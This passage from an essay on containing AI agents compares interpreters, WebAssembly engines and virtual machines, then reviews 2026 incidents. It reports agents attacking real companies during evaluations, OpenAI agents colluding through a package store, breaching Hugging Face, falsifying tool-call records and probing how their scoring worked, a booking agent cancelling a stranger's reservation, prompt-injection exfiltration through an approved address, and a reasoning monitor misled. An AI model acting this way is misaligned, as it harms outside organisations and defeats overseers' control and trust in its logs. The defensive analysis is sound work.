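A smaller machine helps most with this kind of mistake, because the features it leaves out don't need to be filtered. This is the main attraction of Monty's restricted Python and of MicroPython. But small machines tend to gain features. The flaw that let guests use up the host's memory came with streams, part of the third version of WASI, which is another reason to turn off features that guests don't use.

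An interpreter can still have flaws if it is written in a memory-safe language or has a small instruction set. Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out many of the errors that affected Java's C libraries and PHP. But a compiler written in Rust can still generate unsafe machine code, as Cranelift did, and Rust's checks won't catch a rename that fails to require write permission. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that an AI search for logic errors found flaws in the Rust compiler itself and in eBPF, a small bytecode machine inside Linux that checks programs before running them.

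If one sandbox runs inside another, an attacker needs two flaws instead of one. After a Pyodide escape in January 2026, the spreadsheet program Grist now runs Pyodide under Deno, a JavaScript runtime that gives programs no access to files or the network unless someone grants it. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (antiTree, 2026) describes the same idea in Firecracker, a small virtual machine. A helper program restricts which files and resources the Firecracker process can use, gives up its own privileges and then starts Firecracker. An attacker who breaks out of the virtual machine should then control only a process that can do very little.

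The outer layer can have flaws too. The same article describes one in Firecracker's helper, which has to run with full administrator rights while it sets up the restrictions. On ARM computers, the helper wrote to a file without checking that it was the right one. Two layers help most when they share little code, but they won't stop a harmful request that both permit.

Fast patching is necessary but difficult. The Hacker News explains that most Wasmtime versions get security fixes for two months, and one in twelve gets them for two years. Developers who moved to version 42.0.2 in April were following the maintainers' advice, but by October that version had a new critical flaw on every type of processor and a second one on ARM, and it no longer received security fixes.

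Many people also get their software from someone other than its maintainers. Debian's *TEMP-0000000-DA2DA0* lists the Wasmtime packages in three Debian releases as vulnerable to the 8.8-rated file flaw, with no fixed version available. One of those packages is based on Wasmtime 26, which gets no fixes from the Wasmtime project. A company that runs agents needs to know which engine each product contains and who will update that engine, and should be able to stop the agents while waiting for a fix.

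### Comparison with a whole-computer virtual machine

The virtual machines that cloud companies rent out imitate a whole computer, and each runs a full guest operating system. Most of the guest's instructions run directly on the real processor, while hardware features keep the guest out of the host's memory. An agent can install and run almost any software in such a machine, which solves the problem Monperrus had with Rust packages.

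The boundary has to imitate disks, network cards and sometimes a display, which takes a lot of code. Schneier (2026) reports in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an off-the-shelf virtual machine failed to contain GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, in a test. Firecracker, which imitates far fewer devices, did better. According to a passage from the test that a reader quotes below the post, the agent could freeze the computer but did not escape.

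Firecracker still relies on KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The cloud company Vercel uses Firecracker to run customers' code, including code from AI agents. In August 2026 it offered rewards for breaking out. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that a researcher found a previously unknown flaw in KVM and says it gave him full control of the host from inside a guest. Vercel's chief executive confirmed the flaw on 3 October. Much of the industry uses KVM, so a flaw in it can affect many companies at once.

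| | Plain interpreter | Engine with a compiler | Whole-computer virtual machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Slow | Close to full speed | Close to full speed |
| Software the agent can use | Programs for that machine | Programs for that machine | Almost anything |
| What the boundary handles | Named host calls | Named host calls | Disk blocks and network packets |
| Typical places for escapes | Memory errors, host calls | Generated machine code, host calls | Imitated devices, the layer that runs the machines |

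The third row matters for the agent's permissions because rules about files and recipients are hard to write in terms of disk blocks and network packets. UCSD's UNITWRITE has the same problem. A whole-computer virtual machine is better at limiting the damage after an escape. A developer can use both by running the bytecode engine inside a small virtual machine that holds no passwords or other customers' data, so that someone who breaks out of the engine finds little worth taking.

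## Incidents in which agents did harm through what they were allowed to reach

A virtual machine that holds nothing valuable can still do damage if it can reach something valuable outside. In 2026 several AI companies reported that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, often through a connection or service that the developers had left open to them. We can roughly test the p-code approach by asking, for each case, whether an interpreter that worked exactly as designed would have prevented the harm.

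### A connection that should have been off

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computers. In one kind of exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had got out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

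In all six runs, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But Anthropic and the company that built the exercises had misunderstood each other, and the practice machines were online.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data |
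| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Claude published a harmful package on the public index of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour |
| An internal research model | 1 | Claude scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

Claude didn't have to escape from anything, so a better interpreter would probably not have helped. Even if the agent had run inside a flawless WebAssembly engine with a single host call, the exercise would have needed that call to run commands on a practice machine. The commands would have had whatever connections the practice machine had, including the one nobody knew about. An interpreter can deny everything by default only on its own side of a host call.

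The lesson is about configuration. Anthropic writes that it could have tested every path to the internet before the runs began and watched the logs during them. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends automating the first check, so that a program tries to escape the sandbox before each run and confirms that it can't.

Telling the model that it had no internet access was no substitute for disconnecting the machines, and may have made matters worse, because Claude could then treat a real company as part of the exercise. Anthropic mostly accepted this explanation in July, but later concluded that the models had been too ready to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the internet was real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

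The assessment also found that one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A rule limiting which addresses a machine may contact doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

### A package store that became a message board

OpenAI's case began with a service that its agents were allowed to use. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents' code ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Many of the agents had no internet access and no approved way to contact one another. OpenAI let them install software from Artifactory, a package store that it ran on its own network and that could reach the internet to download packages.

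By OpenAI's account, events then went roughly like this:

1. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking whether other agents had a missing file.
2. Two weeks later, an agent used a flaw in the store to make it send requests to the internet on the agent's behalf.
3. In early July, heavy use by agents crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests.
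4. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.
5. On 11 July, agents used publicly exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.
6. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to what had been going on.

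An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders responsible for handling the July crash didn't know the board existed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

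The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which they had to exploit a flaw in software to obtain a flag. It has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and most of the discussion on the board was about those 198. Agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

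METR's numbers are approximate because its team had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The team looked almost entirely at the week from 7 July and did not try to confirm OpenAI's account of what happened before and after it.

### Which steps an interpreter could have stopped

The agents left their sandboxes through a service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use. The news site The Stack points out that, going by OpenAI's disclosures, the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. A correct interpreter would also have passed the agents' requests to that service.

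It could have offered the agents less, though. According to METR, agents posted messages by creating directories in the store, which they could do with the permission they needed to install packages. A host call that accepted only a package name and a version from a fixed list would have kept them from creating directories and from sending the store the unusual requests that exploited its flaws. If the only way out of a sandbox is a large general-purpose server, all of that server's code belongs to the trusted base, but a narrow host call reduces how much of it an agent can exercise.

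Even the narrow call would have left agents a way to communicate. METR notes that before agents started sending messages on purpose, they could see one another's package installations. With 1,024 packages to choose from, each visible installation could carry up to 10 bits, so 48 installations could carry a 100-character message of letters and spaces. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to give each agent a separate copy of the store, or at least hide each agent's activity from the others.

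The sandbox did fail in one part of the incident. METR found that some agents learned to break out of their containers and replace part of the software that carried out tool calls, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, contained false entries of this kind, though the ones METR noticed were all small tests. An interpreter that the agents couldn't break out of would have prevented this. In designs like Monperrus's, the log of tool calls is the main evidence of what an agent did, so the software that writes the log has to be somewhere the guest can't alter it.

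### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in a passage Willison quotes from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) that OpenAI's agents showed both halves of a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. One half is a message that changes what an agent does, and the other is an agent that passes the message on. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all used the same package store, which served as what Lampson called a storage channel. Green thinks email, Slack or shared documents could serve the same role for personal agents that belong to different people.

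The July incident supports the claim that such messages can change what agents do. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

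It is less clear how far this applies to personal agents. OpenAI's agents had similar training, and most of those on the board were stuck on the same kind of impossible task, so they had a reason to cooperate. OpenAI also suspects that they learned to collaborate from other training that let agents work together. Agents with different owners and tasks might ignore a stranger's request more often. But they would not have to discover a channel, because their users have already connected them to one that carries requests all day. Green adds that OpenAI researchers have shown that planted instructions can copy themselves between agents, though nobody has yet seen this outside a laboratory.

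An interpreter around each agent would not break the chain, because each agent would be reading and sending mail, as its user allows. CaMeL's fixed plans would be more likely to break it, because a message from another agent couldn't add a step to them, but they would also keep an agent from finishing some harmless tasks.

### The right service and the wrong reservation

CoSAI describes a smaller case from August 2026, which the Australian broadcaster ABC had reported. A consumer agent running on Claude was booking a gym class for its user when it noticed that the gym's booking service did not check whose reservation it was cancelling. Although nobody had asked the agent to cancel anyone's place, it tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through.

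The agent had permission to cancel reservations through the booking service, but it called the operation with the wrong argument. CoSAI therefore treats this as a failure of authorisation, not of containment, and notes that no sandbox would have stopped it. The agent's permissions specified which operations it could call but not whose reservations it could change. The gym's server was also a confused deputy, because it used its own power over every reservation on behalf of a customer who had a right to only one.

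CoSAI's remedy is to attach each permission to a particular person, action, thing and set of conditions, and to check all of them at every call. A p-code machine is a reasonable place to do this. Compare two versions of a host call for cancelling:

| What the guest supplies | What it can cancel at this gym |
| --- | --- |
| A reservation number | Any reservation whose number it knows or can guess |
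| A handle that the host has issued for one of the user's own reservations | Only the user's reservations |

For the second version, the host has to ask the gym which reservations belong to the user and create a handle for each. The guest can't turn a number into a handle, so it can't refer to a stranger's reservation. This works only if the guest has no other way to reach the gym, such as a general call for sending web requests. It also protects the gym's customers only from this agent, so the gym still needs to fix its server.

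Limits of this kind are much harder to write for an agent with open access to the internet. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created two fake identities and submitted harmful code to a real open-source project. CoSAI counts this as a containment failure because the agent reached systems it shouldn't have been able to reach. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the model's internet access in this test was deliberate. An interpreter with the same permissions would have let the requests through. To prevent the harm, the testers would have needed a boundary that separated reading a project's page from changing the project, and a similar boundary for every other site.

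### How Anthropic contains its own products

*How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes how Anthropic limits what Claude can do in the products it sells, with a different kind of isolation for each. Anthropic published it two months before finding the incidents in its evaluations.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| claude.ai, a chat service | A container on Anthropic's servers, with gVisor handling the code's requests to the operating system | Temporary files, and nothing on the user's computer |
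| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's computer, in a sandbox that the operating system provides | It can read files and change those in the project folder; the network is off unless someone allows it |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A full virtual machine on the user's computer | The folder that the user selects, and approved network addresses |

The choice of boundary depends partly on who supervises the agent. Programmers can usually judge whether a command is safe, but many office workers can't, so Cowork has a stricter boundary that doesn't rely on their judgement. Even programmers stop paying attention, and users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. The sandbox let Anthropic cut the number of requests by 84%.

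Only part of Cowork runs inside the virtual machine. At first the whole agent did, so no program outside could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved out the part that talks to the model, because the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The code that Claude writes still runs inside. Anthropic also moved out the tools that users install on their own computers, and these have the same access that the user's software normally has.

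Anthropic keeps passwords and access keys outside Cowork's virtual machine, in the host's password store. The virtual machine gets a temporary, limited key that the host can cancel. Nothing in the virtual machine can leak a secret that never enters it, whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or the model itself.

In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included reading a file of cloud credentials and sending it to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped this.

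Claude Code also had three flaws that made it act on a downloaded project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that checks must also work during start-up.

### The address that had to stay open

Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed how data could leave that way. An attacker puts a file with hidden instructions into the user's folder, along with a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude follows the instructions and uploads the user's other files to that account. Anthropic said "The sandbox worked perfectly"; the software guarding the network checked the destination and let the files through because Anthropic's address was approved.

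Keeping the user's keys outside didn't help here, because the attacker supplied a key. Anthropic had thought of its address list as the places Claude could talk to. It now regards each entry as a capability that permits everything the service at that address can do, including storing files for any customer. To fix the problem, Anthropic added a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the key issued to that machine.

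In a p-code machine, the equivalent would be a file-upload host call with no key argument. The host would add the user's key itself, so the guest could upload only to the user's account. As with the gym, the solution is to remove an argument that the agent has no good reason to choose.

CoSAI reports tests in which agents used an address of this kind to get onto the internet. The sandbox let them contact only the service that ran their model, but that service could also fetch web pages for its customers. Anthropic's checkpoint also blocks requests to fetch pages this way.

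### The cases by cause

Only some of these cases involved a flaw in the sandbox itself. CoSAI's clearest example is a test Anthropic reported in April 2026. A simulated user asked Claude Mythos Preview to break out of its container and send a message. The model found a way to the wider internet from a system that was meant to reach only a few services. Anthropic notes that the model did not get into any internal system.

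| Case | Main cause | Would a correct interpreter have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview leaves its container | Flaw in the boundary | Probably, if the flaw was in the software that the interpreter replaced |
| OpenAI's agents falsify their records | Flaw in the boundary | Yes, if the guest could not reach the software that kept them |
| Anthropic's evaluations reach real companies | Wrong configuration | No, since the practice machines were online |
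| OpenAI's agents exchange messages | Shared service | Not while they used the same package store |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet | Shared service with flaws of its own | Only with a much narrower host call |
| The gym reservation | Permitted call misused | Only if the call was limited to the user's reservations |
| Files leave Cowork through Anthropic's address | Permitted call misused | Only if the host chose the account |
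| The UK test with open internet access | Permitted call misused | No |

The sorting depends partly on definitions. The package store was the only way out, so it could be counted as part of OpenAI's boundary, which would make its flaw a flaw in the boundary. Calling it a shared service draws attention to something a developer can change before anyone knows about the flaw.

In the bottom half of the table, the interpreter helps only through the design of its host calls. A developer has to decide what each call should accept, and could do much of this work without a virtual machine, for example by writing a program that stands between the agent and the gym. The virtual machine also makes sure that the agent can't bypass that program.

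### What the published cases leave out

The table isn't a fair sample of what goes wrong. Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had reported one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also disclosed a case in the same few weeks. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

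Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in its first review. Including it brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most likely to involve the internet. It found nothing else as serious.

Outsiders have found traces of cases that no company had announced. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) describe several hundred harmful packages that appeared in May on a public index of Ruby software. They attribute the packages to OpenAI's agents, but this is an inference, because they worked only from the public files and had no access to the agents' reasoning. Green suspects that the known cases may be only a small part of the total.

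Because of this bias, the table probably undercounts misuse of permitted calls more than it undercounts break-ins. A break-in at a company leaves damage that somebody may eventually trace, but when an agent sends a private file through a permitted call, the log records a successful, authorised request. Anthropic makes this point about poisoned tool results.

The list may make agents look more harmful than they are in ordinary use. Most of these agents were in hacking tests, with instructions to attack something and some of the usual safeguards off. The incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent that answers mail or books travel would do anything similar.

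The small number of sandbox escapes could mean that the sandboxes were strong, or that the agents had an easier route and didn't need to look for a flaw. Nobody publishes a report when a boundary blocks a call, so we can't tell from a list of failures how much harm boundaries have prevented.

### How a narrow boundary limits the damage

People who build these defences reply that a boundary can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent every misuse. Anthropic says it aims to cap the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do if everything else failed. It believes none of the four incidents in its evaluations would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

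Some of the cases suggest that limiting what an agent can reach limits the harm it can do. The attack on Cowork could take files from the folder that the user had selected, but it could not see the rest of the computer. Anthropic ran its evaluations on computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so those were not exposed even when the internet connection was open. This did not protect outside companies, because there was no boundary between them and the agent. At Hugging Face, CoSAI says that a permanent database password and a reusable network key let the attackers get much further. Passwords that expire at the end of a task would have been less useful to them.

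CoSAI recommends raising an alarm whenever a sandbox blocks an action, because the block may be the first sign that an agent is looking for a way to escape. An interpreter is well suited to this because it handles each request by name. By contrast, Cowork's virtual machine prevents some customers' security software from monitoring what happens inside it.

Anthropic's established components, such as gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines, held up, but the network checkpoint it had written itself let the files out. A p-code machine written for one company's agent would be new software like that checkpoint, so it would be safer to use an engine that many people have already attacked and repaired, and to write new code only for the host calls.
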